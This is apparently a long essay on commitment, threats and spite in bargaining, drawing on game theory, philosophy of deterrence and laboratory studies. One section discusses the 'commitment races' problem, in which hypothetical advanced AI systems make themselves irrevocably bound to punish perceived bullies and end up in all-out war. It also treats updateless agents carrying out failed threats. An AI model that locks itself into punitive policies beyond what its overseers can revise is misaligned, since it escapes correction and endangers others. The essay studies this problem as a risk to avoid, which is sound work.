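### Meeting again and again

Pei studies what happens when the same two players bargain repeatedly. In each period they have a new prize to divide, which they lose if their commitments are incompatible. Each player can commit, at a small cost, to a share between half and the whole. If neither commits, they divide the prize as they did the last time they reached a division, so a player who concedes in one period sets a precedent for later ones.

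If the default division changed independently of the players' actions, they would behave as in a single meeting and never commit to less than the whole prize. But with precedents, Pei finds equilibria in which both players commit to exactly half in almost every period, as long as they are patient enough and the cost of committing is low enough. Committing to half protects a player because if Sam stays free to save the cost, Ruth can take the whole prize, and the precedent gives her nearly everything from then on. She occasionally tries this, and he occasionally stays free, but both become rare as the players become more patient.

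These equilibria do not depend on punishments that both players would want to cancel, because at the start of any period the players could gain almost nothing by renegotiating. So commitment can protect a fair division as well as upset one.

Pei proves that such equilibria exist, but not that players will find them. The game also has continuations in which both players demand the whole prize in nearly every period and get next to nothing. Kokotajlo refers to a related result, the folk theorem, which shows that repeated play can support a wide range of outcomes, including very unequal ones. A clash in Pei's model destroys only one period's prize, so both players can try again. They would have no such chance after a war that destroyed one of them, or after a commitment that no one could ever revise.

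### Binding commitments in the laboratory

In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) tested whether people are as greedy as the one-meeting theory predicts. They recruited 288 students in Jena, Germany, and had pairs divide €12. A proposer suggested a division and a responder accepted or rejected it. If they failed to agree, the proposer got €2 and the responder got nothing. Each student played 16 rounds, each with a different partner.

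Each student played one of three versions. In the ordinary version, nobody could commit. In the second, the responder could first commit to rejecting any offer below a stated amount, and the proposer saw that amount before making an offer. In the third, both players committed to minimums at the same time, and they could not reach a deal if the two minimums added up to more than €12. No one could revoke a commitment.

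If the players care only about money, a responder who can commit should demand €10, leaving the proposer the €2 he would get anyway. When both can commit, the proposer should not bother, because he can wait to see the responder's minimum and keep the rest. (Other equilibria exist in this version, including an equal split, but they require each to be sure of what the other will do.)

Responders used their power but made moderate commitments, which averaged about €6.45, just above half. Nobody committed to €10. By the last rounds, they earned over €2 more per round than responders who could not commit. Contrary to the prediction, proposers also committed when they could, and by the end nearly everyone in that version committed to €5 or €6.

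Collisions became rare as the students gained experience. By the final round, agreement was about 21 percentage points more likely when only the responder could commit than in the ordinary version, and 26 points more likely when both could. When both could commit, the agreement rate had risen by about 2 points a round. Chlaß and Miettinen attribute the students' moderation to reciprocity and a concern that both sides have similar opportunities.

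This is good evidence that being able to commit does not by itself make people demand everything or end up in deadlock. But the students knew exactly how much there was to divide, an equal split was an obvious settlement, and they could learn from 16 low-stakes attempts. An agent that makes one commitment for a high-stakes dispute it knows little about has none of these advantages. Chlaß and Miettinen also describe a 2024 experiment by Chen and colleagues, in which some responders learned of the proposer's commitment before making their own and others did not. Knowing made no difference to what responders committed to, which suggests that people do not always adjust to the risk of deadlock.

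### Two ideas of bullying

Agents can also collide when neither is greedy. *The Commitment Races problem* describes two hypothetical advanced AI systems that think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies them. Their definitions of bullying are both sensible but differ slightly. One system counts demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution allows as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Many years later they meet, learn about each other and are locked into all-out war.

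Nash's solution maximizes the product of the two sides' gains, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain. When the two sides are in identical positions, both solutions split the gains equally, so the systems would have nothing to fight about.

Suppose instead that Ruth and Sam have 100 hectares to divide. Each hectare is worth the same to either of them, but Sam can farm no more than 50. Nash's solution gives them 50 hectares each, because that division maximizes the product of their gains. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives Ruth 66⅔ hectares and Sam 33⅓, which is two thirds of the most each could hope for (100 for Ruth and 50 for Sam).

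If Ruth has sworn to punish anyone who leaves her with less than 66⅔ hectares, and Sam has sworn to punish anyone who leaves him with less than 50, they need 116⅔ hectares to avoid punishing each other, but there are only 100. Each sees the other as a bully who wants 16⅔ hectares more than they are due. Yet both made their commitments in self-defence, without wanting to take anything from the other, and the punishment will now hurt both of them far more than losing 16⅔ hectares would have.

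They would have discovered the problem if they had talked a little more before they swore. More skill in game theory might not have helped, since both rules follow from properties that a fair division might plausibly have. Further study could even lead to another rule. In *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, Dutta builds a model in which the penalty for backing down becomes very large. The predicted outcome is the Kalai solution, which divides the gains in fixed proportions and can differ from both of the others.

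### Would capable agents avoid the race?

One objection is that agents clever enough to make such commitments would also see where they lead. Kokotajlo considers this objection in the form "Surely they wouldn't be so stupid". A post from April 2025 makes a similar claim in its title, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI is artificial superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people). An agent that understood the danger could, for example, make its demands less rigid or include a fallback in case they clashed with another agent's.

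Kokotajlo replies that the race affects when agents commit, and so how much they understand at the time. An agent that hurries into a bad commitment may later become wise enough to see the mistake, but it will already be bound. One of Kokotajlo's friends, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, but luckily she had no way to make the threat binding. Soon after learning about updatelessness, Kokotajlo himself resolved to be updateless from then on, and he is now glad that he couldn't bind himself at the time.

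This reply is strongest for agents that can bind themselves while still immature. It is weaker if agents can make reliable commitments only after they have learned a good deal about bargaining. People may also bind an agent before it can think for itself, by building in a policy that seems fair to them. The agent's later intelligence would then help only if they had left it free to revise the policy.

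Foresight does not remove the incentive either. Ruth and Sam understood their game perfectly when they demanded 60, and they still collided in 4 per cent of meetings. When they could demand everything, they collided in 96 per cent. Neither could have done better by thinking harder, because each was already making the best choice given what the other was doing. Both would have been better off with a way to ensure that neither committed, or that their commitments were compatible. Agents that are good at solving problems alone may not be able to arrange this with others.

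Suppose, though, that Ruth is intelligent enough to predict what Sam will do. If she always responds in the way that is best for her, they will never collide, but Sam can exploit her by committing to 60, or even 99, because she will foresee it and take what is left. If she realises this, she may prefer to commit before predicting anything, so her intelligence helps her avoid a collision only if she is willing to yield.

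Kokotajlo also discusses the objection that any AI system that falls for "commit now, before the others do" would fall for many other silly arguments for acting at once, and so would be too foolish to hurt anybody. He hopes this is true but would not count on it. The comparison with silly arguments is not quite fair, because committing first does benefit an agent whose opponents are free and ready to give in, though it is a mistake to assume that they are.

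The objection is more convincing when agents have a shared standard and a chance to learn, as the students in Jena did. Highly capable agents might reach such a standard by reasoning alone, if there is one they would all recognise as right. The case of the two bullying rules gives reason to doubt that there always is. An agent that expects everyone to converge on its own standard may also be more willing to punish those who don't. Kokotajlo does not claim that disastrous commitments are the default outcome.

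## Whether it is rational to carry out the harm

An agent that has only decided to carry out a threat can still change its mind, unlike a driver in a game of chicken who has thrown out her steering wheel. Suppose the agent's threat has failed, and doing the harm would leave it worse off and gain it nothing. Should it still do the harm?

This question does not arise for many real threats. Lewis (1984), in *Devil's bargains and the real world*, points out that the agent could perhaps have bluffed, made the harm automatic, or left the other side unsure what would happen. Carrying out the harm may also do some good, for example because the agent has staked its reputation on it. The question is hard when only a sincere intention could have influenced the other side and the agent would have no other reason to act on it.

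Finkelstein argues that rational agents can't rely on bluffing. If bluffing were rational, a rational opponent would know that and treat every threat as a bluff. It may be rational to commit to a threat with an automatic device, such as a pill that will make someone carry it out, but it doesn't follow that carrying it out is rational.

### The toxin puzzle

It may be hard even to form such an intention. In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, Kavka (1978) argued that a rational intention has to rest on reasons for doing the intended thing, not just on the advantages of having the intention. His 1983 puzzle, retold by Finkelstein, raises the same difficulty without any threats. An eccentric billionaire will put a million dollars in a woman's bank account by midnight if she forms the intention to drink a toxin the next day. The toxin would make her ill for 24 hours but do no lasting damage. The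 billionaire has a nearly infallible way of telling what she intends.

She would gladly be ill for a day in return for a million dollars. But by the time she has to drink the toxin, the money will either be in her account or not, and drinking won't change that. She knows tonight that she will have good reason not to drink it tomorrow, so it is hard to see how she could sincerely intend to. She can tell herself that she will, but in Kavka's view this is only trying to form the intention.

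An agent making a threat faces the same problem. Its opponent, like the billionaire, responds to what the agent intends, and carrying out the threat comes too late to change that response. Either the agent will have no reason to carry out the threat, in which case a rational agent may be unable to form the useful intention, or the earlier benefit of intending to act somehow gives it a reason to act later.

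### Gauthier's argument for keeping to the plan

*Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier 1994) defends the second answer, at least for assurances, with an example adapted from David Hume. A farmer's crops will be ready next week and his neighbour's a week after that. Both would do better harvesting together than alone. The neighbour will help first only if she expects help in return, and she is a good judge of sincerity. But the farmer is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, so once his own crops are in, he would gain nothing by helping her. If he always chooses the act with the best consequences from that moment on, he won't help. She can work this out, so each of them harvests alone.

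Gauthier thinks such a farmer has misunderstood his own reasons. The farmer's aim is for his life to go as well as possible, and his reasons are supposed to come from that aim. He would profit most by giving a sincere assurance and then breaking it, but he can't choose to do both, because giving the assurance sincerely means intending to keep it. The best course he can choose is to give the assurance and keep it. So he has a reason to help his neighbour even after he has got everything he wanted from her.

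Gauthier had already applied this sort of reasoning to deterrence in 1984. As Finkelstein describes the principle, an agent should compare whole plans, adopt the best one, and then follow it without reassessing the benefits of each act. If the best plan in advance was to threaten and, if necessary, carry out the threat, it is rational to carry it out when the threat fails. By the same principle, the woman should drink the toxin. Brams and Kilgour object that Gauthier's calculation for threats makes sense only if a prior commitment guarantees that the agent will carry them out, not if the agent is free to reconsider.

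### Judging each act by its own prospects

Lewis agrees with Gauthier that it can be rational to form the intention to retaliate, but not that this makes it rational to retaliate. He writes, "To form an intention today is one thing. To retaliate tomorrow is something else." He sees no inconsistency in approving of the intention and condemning the retaliation, even though the intention may cause the retaliation.

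Lewis takes seriously one argument on Gauthier's side. An intention has to include something that would move the agent to act, such as a desire. If an agent gives itself a desire to retaliate, retaliating will satisfy one of its desires, and so seems rational. Lewis replies that retaliating is rational only in a minimal sense, because the new desire doesn't fit with the agent's other desires.

A similar position holds that it can be rational to make oneself irrational. Gauthier attributes it to an objector who, he says, might be the philosopher Derek Parfit. On this view, the farmer should convince himself that he has good reason to return the help, because he will do better if he believes this, even though it is false. Gauthier finds it troubling that someone could act successfully on their reasons and yet expect to do worse by the aim those reasons come from. But he concedes that his own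 account can't entirely avoid this, since people deliberate at different times and their prospects look different at each time.

The dispute is about whether the benefits of being disposed to do something can show that doing it is rational. Suppose the billionaire paid people to believe that two and two make five. It might be worth acquiring the belief, but the payment would be no evidence for it. Lewis can likewise say that an intention to retaliate might be worth forming, but that its benefits don't show that retaliating is rational. Gauthier has a better case than someone defending false arithmetic, because he takes reasons for action to depend on the agent's aims, and the sum of two and two doesn't depend on them. But the aims alone don't settle whether the agent should use them to assess plans or single acts. In *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*,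 MacIntosh judges theories by Gauthier's own test of how well each would advance the aim of rationality if people obeyed it. He finds problems with the usual theory and with both the 1984 and the 1994 versions of Gauthier's.

### When the plan has already failed

Even someone who accepts Gauthier's argument about the farmer may hesitate to apply it to threats. The farmer who returns his neighbour's help is still better off than if they had never made the arrangement, but an agent whose threat has failed would have been better off without its plan.

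As Finkelstein recounts, Gauthier came to see this as a real difference. In 1994 he suggested that an agent could justify carrying out a failed threat as part of a general policy of making threats, which might benefit the agent overall even though this threat had not. He later gave up that argument too. If the first threat under the policy fails, the agent has so far gained nothing from the policy and may never have the later successes that would justify it.

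Finkelstein tries to close the gap by treating a chance of a benefit as a benefit. Suppose the farmer's field is so large that his neighbour offers only to toss a coin to decide whether she helps him, in return for his certain help later. He agrees, loses the toss and gets no help. He still received the chance he bargained for, so if Gauthier is right about ordinary assurances, the farmer should help her. Courts have reasoned similarly when they compensated patients for losing a chance of recovery. Likewise, making a threat would give someone a chance of getting what he wants, and carrying out the threat if it fails would be what he gives in return for that chance.

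Her main example is Abigail, who wants a job and threatens to tell Burt's wife about his affair if he applies for it. The affair is with Abigail herself, so telling would cost her the equivalent of $300. Keeping Burt from applying is worth $1,000 to her, and the threat raises the chance of this from 20 to 40 per cent. The threat therefore has an expected benefit of $200 and, because it has a 60 per cent chance of failing, an expected cost of $180. By Gauthier's 1984 standard, she should make the threat and carry it out if it fails.

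Finkelstein instead counts the full $300, because that is the cost Abigail will face when she decides whether to tell. Since $200 is less than $300, it would be irrational to carry out the threat, and so irrational to make it. The result would be the same if Abigail had to pay the $300 up front, like the plaintiff in a nuisance suit. This stricter test rules out many threats, and Finkelstein thinks it explains why many people doubt that nuclear retaliation could ever be rational.

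However, this reasoning oddly mixes two standpoints, because Abigail counts the cost as she sees it after Burt has applied but the benefit as she saw it before. If she assessed both after he applied, the benefit would be zero. Finkelstein can answer that the farmer's benefit is also in the past when he has to return the help. She also says that she is assuming Gauthier's view of assurances, not defending it. So she gives people who accept that view a reason to extend it to some threats, but she offers nothing to persuade Lewis.

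### Threatening what it would be wrong to do

The moral version of the problem can be harder, because the agent may have selfless reasons for making the threat. Kavka imagines a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate. If the attack came anyway, retaliation would kill millions of innocent people and might destroy the human race, so the nation would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate. Yet forming the intention would very probably prevent a catastrophe without anyone getting hurt.

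Kavka assumes that when great harm and injustice are at stake, an agent should do whatever has the best expected consequences, as long as this carries little risk of doing something inherently evil. It follows that the nation should form the intention, even though it would be wrong to act on it. This contradicts what he calls the Wrongful Intentions Principle, that it is wrong to intend what one knows to be wrong. The principle is very plausible in ordinary cases. If a man sets out to murder his neighbour and the neighbour dies of a heart attack first, the man seems just as bad as a murderer.

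Kavka replies that the would-be murderer wants his neighbour dead, whereas someone may want to have a deterrent intention without wanting to act on it. Such an intention also directly changes what other people do, and the principle does not account for this. In *Deterrence and Deontology*, McMahan also rejects the argument from wrongful intentions, which he calls the most familiar moral objection to nuclear deterrence, though he thinks there are other strong arguments against deterrence. People who think it is always wrong to run even a small risk of deliberately killing innocents will reject Kavka's assumption and therefore the paradox.

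If Kavka is right, a good and rational person can't form the intention, because they see that they would have conclusive reasons not to act on it. They might have to corrupt themselves first, for instance by going through a programme of re-education until they cared more about retribution than about innocent lives. Bluffing would usually be easier, but Kavka answers that someone could do both, in case the bluff alone didn't work. Lewis declines to give a single verdict on people who have formed such an intention, and thinks we can judge them separately for having protected their country and for being ready to commit a massacre. He also thinks the paradox has nothing to do with the nuclear deterrence that the United States actually practised.

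None of this would excuse carrying out the threat. Larry Alexander and Warren Quinn, two philosophers Finkelstein discusses, try to justify it. They argue that if it is permissible to threaten a wrongdoer, it is permissible to set up a machine that will carry out the threat, and that a person may do by hand whatever the machine may do. Alexander accepts that a town could therefore machine-gun people for trespassing on the courthouse lawn, as long as it had given them enough notice. Finkelstein objects to the step from the machine to the person, because the town can still hope to prevent the trespass when it sets up the machine, but someone who decides to shoot after the trespass can't.

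Finkelstein instead proposes a moral version of her test. The benefit of making a wrong less likely has to outweigh the full wrong of doing the harm, with no discount for the chance that the threat would have worked. Shooting trespassers fails this test because keeping people off a lawn is worth too little. Using force against a dangerous fleeing suspect might pass if the warning was likely enough to stop him. She admits that nobody can measure moral harms and benefits precisely, and suggests that whether such practices are justified may depend on whether the people subject to them could all agree to them in advance.

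Extortion would have trouble passing a test of this kind, because a threat to take something from an innocent person prevents no wrong that could count in its favour. Carrying out such a threat could still be rational for a selfish agent if Gauthier's early view were correct.

### Updateless agents

An updateless agent keeps to the policy that looked best beforehand, so it will carry out a failed threat if that policy requires it. In the example with A and B, an updateless A still acts on its expectation, from before B responded, of gaining 7, so it does the harm after B refuses. A doesn't need a machine or a pill to make it follow through, and B has good reason to believe the threat if B can tell how A makes decisions.

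This resembles Gauthier's early view, but an updateless agent need not have made any plan. Suppose B steals from A, and A had never considered the possibility. A punishes B if it would have chosen a policy of punishing thieves had it considered theft beforehand. A considers only the benefits and costs it would have expected at the start, whereas Finkelstein's Abigail asks whether what she hoped to gain was worth the full cost of acting.

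Lewis's objection applies here too, because the harm is as useless as before. A defender of updatelessness can correctly reply that agents with this disposition do better on average, judged from the earlier standpoint, but this doesn't show that the earlier standpoint was a good one.

### Why the race continues

Suppose Ruth and Sam could divide 100 equally, but Sam has irrevocably committed to demanding 60. Ruth can accept 40, or refuse and leave them both with nothing. If she considers only the consequences of her choice now, she accepts. An updateless Ruth instead considers which policy would have looked best before she learned of his demand.

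Whether Ruth does better with a policy of refusing Sam's demands or accepting them depends on whether he checks how she responds to such demands before making one. If he checks and sees that she refuses, he makes no commitment and she gets 50. If he doesn't check, he demands 60 regardless, and refusing gets her nothing. A policy of accepting gets her 40 either way. If Ruth initially thought Sam was 90 per cent likely to check, refusing was worth 45 to her on average, so she now refuses. At 70 per cent, refusing was worth only 35, so she accepts.

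In both cases she faces the same Sam and the same demand, and she now knows that he didn't check. Her choice depends entirely on what she used to believe. If she started at 90 per cent, she gives up 40 to make Sam lose 60. This is spiteful, even though she has no wish to hurt him.

It also matters when Ruth stopped updating. Suppose her estimate fell from 90 per cent on Monday to 70 per cent by Friday because she had learned more about people like Sam. If she takes Monday as her standpoint she will refuse, and if she takes Friday she will accept. Friday's estimate is better informed, but by then she may also have heard that Sam is already committed, and if she takes that into account she will have to give way. So she and Sam both have a reason to fix their standpoints before they learn too much. They are now hurrying to stop learning about each other rather than to make a particular demand.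 An agent that was updateless from the beginning would not have to choose a date, but it would be stuck with its initial beliefs.

Updateless agents can still use evidence. For example, Ruth's policy could be to accept 40 if Sam proves he had no way of checking. This would avoid a pointless deadlock, but it would also give Sam a reason to make sure he can't check.

Ruth could compromise by refusing only some of the time. If she accepts a demand for 60 with 80 per cent probability, Sam gets 48 on average, which is less than the 50 he would get by staying free. He then has no reason to demand 60, and if he does anyway, she loses 8 on average instead of 40. This is an improvement, but it still assumes that Sam takes her policy into account and that they agree on what a fair share is. If Sam thinks he deserves 60, he may have a policy of punishing people who punish him for asking.

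A more general defence of updatelessness is that an updateless agent should do at least as well as an ordinary agent, because it can consider every policy the ordinary agent might follow, including updating, and adopt the best one. But it judges policies by its starting beliefs, which may be badly wrong. For example, an agent that took every sunrise as evidence that the sun would not rise again would become more mistaken every day, and would see nothing wrong with a policy based on this reasoning. Real agents are unlikely to start with beliefs this perverse, but they are very likely to start without having thought of many of the situations and opponents they will meet.

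A proposal called open-minded updatelessness tries to solve this last problem. An open-minded updateless agent revises its starting beliefs when it becomes aware of a possibility it had never considered, but not when it learns which of the possibilities it had considered is true. If it had never occurred to Ruth that Sam might not check, she could ask what policy she would have chosen had she thought of it. This protects her from some consequences of committing in ignorance. But if she had thought of it and misjudged the odds, she would still refuse. The proposal also does not ensure that Ruth and Sam will end up with compatible policies, since they may be aware of the same possibilities and still disagree about how likely each one is.

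Perhaps no simple rule does well against every kind of opponent. If so, the problem lies in decision theory itself, and would remain even if agents followed the best available theory perfectly. The best they could do might be a messy mixture of racing and trading, in which everyone tries to make clever commitments while limiting the damage. A more hopeful reply is that wise people handle such situations tolerably well without a formula, by relying on judgement and long-standing norms of fairness. But they also often give in to threats, and many of their norms developed among people who could take back a foolish oath.

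## How spite and vengefulness work as commitments

An agent that wants revenge, like the angry seller in Schelling's story of the house, would rather carry out a threat that has failed than drop it, so it needs nothing else to make it follow through.

### Wanting to do the harm

In the example with A and B, A demands something worth 10 and threatens to harm B if B refuses. Carrying out the threat would make A lose 5 and B lose 40, so a selfish A won't do it once B has refused. Suppose instead that A's satisfaction is its own payoff minus s times B's payoff, where s measures how much A wants B to do badly. Carrying out the threat then changes A's satisfaction by −5 + 40s, which is positive when s is above 1/8. So the threat is credible even if A cares nearly eight times as much about its own losses as about B's.

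Stronger spite also makes A harder to buy off. If A were selfish and had bound itself to do the harm, it would still accept a payment of 3 not to do it. But if s is 0.5, doing the harm is worth 15 to A. A payment of t is worth 1.5t to A, because A also enjoys B's loss of the money, so B would have to pay 10. A demanded 10 in the first place, so B gains nothing by refusing and haggling later.

Unconditional spite would spoil this threat, however, because A would harm B even after B gave in. To get anything from B, A has to want to hurt B only if B refuses. Revenge is conditional in this way, which may be one reason it is so much more common than general malice. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton observe in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (2023) that people rarely want to seriously harm others unconditionally, but that the desire to punish perceived wrongs is very common.

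The economist Jack Hirshleifer described emotions as guarantors of threats and promises in a 1987 essay. Schelling's work inspired the economist Robert Frank's book *Passions within Reason* (1988), which argues that moral feelings let people credibly commit to acts that would otherwise be irrational. For example, it is safer to lend money to someone who would feel guilty about keeping it, and riskier to cheat someone who would fly into a rage.

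On this account, vengefulness spread because people known to be vengeful did better in disputes, and so had more children or more imitators. People don't become vengeful as a bargaining tactic. A vengeful person may know nothing about bargaining and simply want to get even.

### Spiteful drivers

General spite does work in Chicken, because going straight itself hurts the other driver. With the payoffs used earlier, a driver gets 5 for going straight while the other swerves, 3 if both swerve, 1 for swerving alone and 0 in a crash. Suppose the first driver values her own payoff minus s times the second driver's. If he swerves, she compares 5 − s with 3 − 3s and prefers to go straight. If he goes straight, she compares 0 with 1 − 5s and prefers to crash when s is above 0.2.

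Above that level, she goes straight whatever he does. If he is selfish and sees this, he swerves and gets 1, and she gets 5, just as if she had thrown out her steering wheel. Milder spite may not help her. If s is 0.1, she would still swerve for a driver who was sure to go straight, and he may know it. Two drivers with s above 0.2 will crash even if they recognise each other, because each prefers a crash to giving way.

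Spite can spread in a large population where drivers meet at random, can see whether the other is spiteful, and types that earn more become more common. Two selfish drivers play the mixed equilibrium, in which each goes straight two thirds of the time and gets 5/3 on average. A lone spiteful driver gets 5 every time, so spiteful drivers become more common and meet each other more often. If they make up a share y of the population, they get 5(1 − y) on average, while selfish drivers get y + (5/3)(1 − y). These averages are equal when y is 10/13, about 77 per cent.

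At that point, about 59 per cent of meetings are crashes between two spiteful drivers. Pairs of selfish drivers also crash sometimes, which brings the total crash rate to about 62 per cent. The average payoff has fallen from 5/3 to 15/13, and spiteful drivers no longer do better than selfish ones. The table compares this with two variations. In one, selfish drivers who meet toss a coin to decide who swerves. In the other, each driver in a crash gets −10 instead of 0.

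| | Spiteful share | Average payoff if all are selfish | Average payoff once spite has spread | Crashes once spite has spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original example** | 77% | 1.67 | 1.15 | 62% |
| **Selfish pairs toss a coin** | 67% | 3.00 | 1.67 | 44% |
| **A crash gives each −10** | 17% | 2.69 | 2.40 | 5% |

Selection makes the population worse off in every case. Selfish drivers who cooperate well with each other have more to lose, and their cooperation does not keep spite out. Worse crashes limit spite, but they also raise the level of spite a driver needs in order to go straight whatever the other does. With crashes at −10, s must be above about 0.73.

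Chicken favours spite because the more likely one driver is to go straight, the less the other gains by doing so. *The dynamic evolution of preferences* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2006) gives conditions for working out which preferences will prevail in a wide range of games. In models of this kind, agents act on their preferences, but their material payoffs determine which preferences become more common. Selection can therefore favour an agent that doesn't try to maximise its material payoff over one that does.

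### Spite has to show

If drivers can't tell who is spiteful, a selfish driver can respond only to how often drivers in general go straight. If fewer than two thirds of drivers are spiteful, the selfish ones go straight just often enough to bring the overall rate to two thirds. At that rate, swerving and going straight both yield 5/3, so spiteful drivers do no better than selfish ones. If more than two thirds are spiteful, the spiteful drivers do worse. Hidden spite may persist in the population, but it has no advantage that would make it spread.

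Selection does not favour preferences about other people's payoffs when nobody can observe those preferences, according to Macé and colleagues' account of a 2007 study by Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya.

However, spite can be an advantage even if others only occasionally recognise it. If selfish drivers recognise a lone spiteful driver one time in ten, she gets 5 on those occasions and 5/3 on the others, for an average of 2, which is more than the 5/3 that selfish drivers get. Heifetz and colleagues also adapt their method to preferences that others can observe only imperfectly.

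Selfish drivers can gain by faking spite. A selfish driver who looks spiteful gets 5 against selfish drivers who believe her, and she can still swerve when she meets someone who is really spiteful. She does better than the spiteful drivers, so her type spreads until looking spiteful is no longer good evidence of spite. Selfish drivers then stop swerving for drivers who look spiteful, and faking no longer helps either. Spite can remain a useful commitment only if it is hard to fake, or if others keep getting better at detecting fakes.

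Spite is also less useful when people can choose whom to deal with. A person offering to divide some money would rather approach someone who rarely refuses. The drivers in Chicken cannot avoid each other, and neither can two neighboring states, but customers can shop elsewhere, so a shopkeeper who takes revenge on difficult ones may soon lose them all.

### Managers who want to beat the competition

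Schelling's example is giving sadists the authority to punish. A business can do something similar but milder by hiring a manager who wants to beat the competition.

Imagine two firms that sell the same product, which costs nothing to make, at a price of 12 minus their total output. If both maximise profit, each produces 4 units, the price is 4 and each earns 16. Now suppose the second firm's owner pays a manager according to how far the firm's profit exceeds its rival's. The manager does best by producing 6, whatever the rival does. If the rival knows this, it cuts its output to 3. The price falls to 3, and the manager's firm earns 18 while its rival earns 9. But if both owners hire such managers, both firms produce 6, the price falls to zero and neither firm earns anything.

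Koçkesen, Ok and Sethi (1997), in *The Strategic Advantage of Negatively Interdependent Preferences*, show that this advantage does not depend on such convenient numbers. They study players who care about both their own payoff and how it compares with the average. Under standard assumptions about demand and costs, a firm with such preferences earns more than a profit-maximising rival when they compete by choosing output. An owner who can offer a contract based partly on relative profit will therefore do so in every subgame perfect equilibrium. However, the rival has to know the contract, which is questionable when firms can keep contracts private or change them quietly.

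If the firms compete on price, the spiteful manager may reduce the owner's profit and still earn more than the rival. Suppose each firm sells 12 units, minus twice its own price, plus the rival's price. Two profit-maximising firms each charge 4 and earn 32. A manager who wants to beat the rival charges 3, and the rival responds by charging 3.75. The manager's firm then earns 29.25 and the rival 28.13. An owner who cared only about profit would not hire this manager. But if investors back whichever firm earns more, spiteful management may spread even though it lowers both firms' profits.

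Spite can be favoured in two ways, but it works as a commitment only in the first. It can make others back down, which leaves the spiteful agent better off than it would have been without the spite. It can also hurt competitors more than it hurts the agent, which is enough when success depends on doing better than they do.

Koçkesen and colleagues also give an exception that resembles Chicken. Two players get 10 each if both are peaceful and 1 each if both are aggressive. If only one is aggressive, that player gets 15 and the other gets 5. A player who cares moderately about relative payoffs still prefers backing down and getting 5 to both players getting 1, so there is an equilibrium in which this player backs down and the selfish one gets 15. Like the driver whose s is only 0.1, this player wants to beat the other side too weakly to stand firm. *The strategic advantage of negatively interdependent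 preferences in action-monotonic games* (Hehenkamp 2006) finds that the advantage also exists in games outside the classes that Koçkesen and colleagues studied.

### Anger in people

In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money, and if the responder rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive amount, but many reject small offers. Blount (1995) found that responders rejected fewer small offers when a computer had generated them, which suggests that they react partly to what the proposer did to them and not only to the unequal amounts.

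If these refusals work as commitments, responders should gain when proposers know about them. Fehr and Fischbacher (2003) let some proposers see what their responder had accepted or rejected before. Responders demanded more when proposers could see their record, so some were building a reputation. But responders also rejected low offers when nobody would learn of it. People can recognise this tendency to some extent, since van Leeuwen and colleagues (2018) found that participants who saw only photographs did better than chance at guessing who had rejected an unfair offer.

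Visible anger seems to make threats more believable. PsyPost's *Angry faces back up verbal threats making them seem more credible* describes an online negotiation study by Reed, DeScioli and Pinker with 870 participants. The researchers reasoned that an angry face is better evidence than words that a negotiator will walk away, because it is harder to control. They expected an angry face to add nothing to a demand that already seemed fair, such as an equal split.

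Anger may matter between states too. *Anger Expressions and Coercive Credibility in International Crises* (Yoon 2025) combined a dataset of leaders' public statements with an experiment. Participants inferred from anger that the side making the threat was more resolved and less sensitive to the costs of conflict. Threats without anger had little credibility and could backfire. But the side receiving a threat can't see whether the leader is really angry, so leaders have a reason to fake it.

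Dufwenberg and colleagues also tested how anger might make threats credible in their experiment on threats, where one player could share or grab and the other could punish a grab. In their model, people become frustrated when the best they can still get is less than they expected, and frustration makes them willing to pay to hurt the other player. Frustration works like s, except that it depends on what the person expected.

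In the version where the second player gets $15 from sharing and $5 from accepting a grab, a grab leaves him $10 short if he expected sharing. He can then give up his $5 to make the first player lose $15. If he expected the grab, he isn't frustrated and accepts it, however prone to anger he is. Sending a threat can therefore help make it credible, because a second player who expects his threat to work will be angrier when it fails.

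Dufwenberg and colleagues asked participants what they believed and planned. In the simpler games, first players on average put the chance of punishment at 41 per cent when messages were not allowed and 60 per cent after receiving a message. Second players put their own chance of punishing a grab at 38 per cent without messages and 45 per cent with them. Second players did not choose whether their session allowed messages, so this difference did not arise just because more vengeful people chose to threaten.

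In practice, however, second players who faced a grab punished it about 30 per cent of the time whether or not messages were allowed. This comparison may hide an effect, because messages also changed which second players faced a grab. Allowing messages raised second players' earnings and lowered first players', but the two together earned $1.05 more because successful threats avoided some punishment.

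Earlier experiments give mixed evidence on whether threats work and whether people carry them out. In *Threats*, Dufwenberg, Li and Smith (2019) review a study by Croson and colleagues in which responders who threatened to reject low offers received better ones, and were more likely to reject the low offers they did get. In a study by Masclet and colleagues, threats increased contributions to a shared fund, but the effect weakened as the game went on. Ellingsen and Johannesson found that people tended to keep their promises but not their threats. However, they recorded only nine threats. Five of the people who made them had the chance to carry them out, and only one did.

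### Revenge without deterrence

Vengefulness may have evolved because it deters people, but a 2019 review by Jackson, Choi and Gelfand found it doubtful that people taking revenge think about deterrence. According to the review, as quoted by Macé and colleagues, people do mention deterrence when asked to justify revenge, and they feel better about revenge that has brought about a positive change. But when they decide how severe a punishment should be, they pay more attention to whether it fits the offence than to whether it will prevent future harm. They also take revenge in economic games on partners they know they will never meet again. Vengeful people often feel less safe from future harm than others do.

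These findings are less damaging to the commitment theory than they may seem. A person who took revenge only when it would prevent future harm would not be committed to revenge, and an offender about to leave town would have nothing to fear. A desire for revenge that doesn't depend on future benefits gives that offender a reason to be afraid. The desire has to remain even when revenge is useless, because a selfish person would then let the offender go.

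However, the findings don't show that vengefulness evolved as a commitment. Taking revenge on a stranger in an anonymous game brings no benefit, and the stranger could not have known beforehand how vengeful the other person was. The desire for revenge may have evolved among people who usually met again, and may now operate where it no longer helps. People also care about matching the punishment to the offence, whereas a purely strategic threatener would often want to threaten far more. Some people do take wildly disproportionate revenge, but Macé and colleagues suggest this may be a desire for deterrence that has generalised badly.

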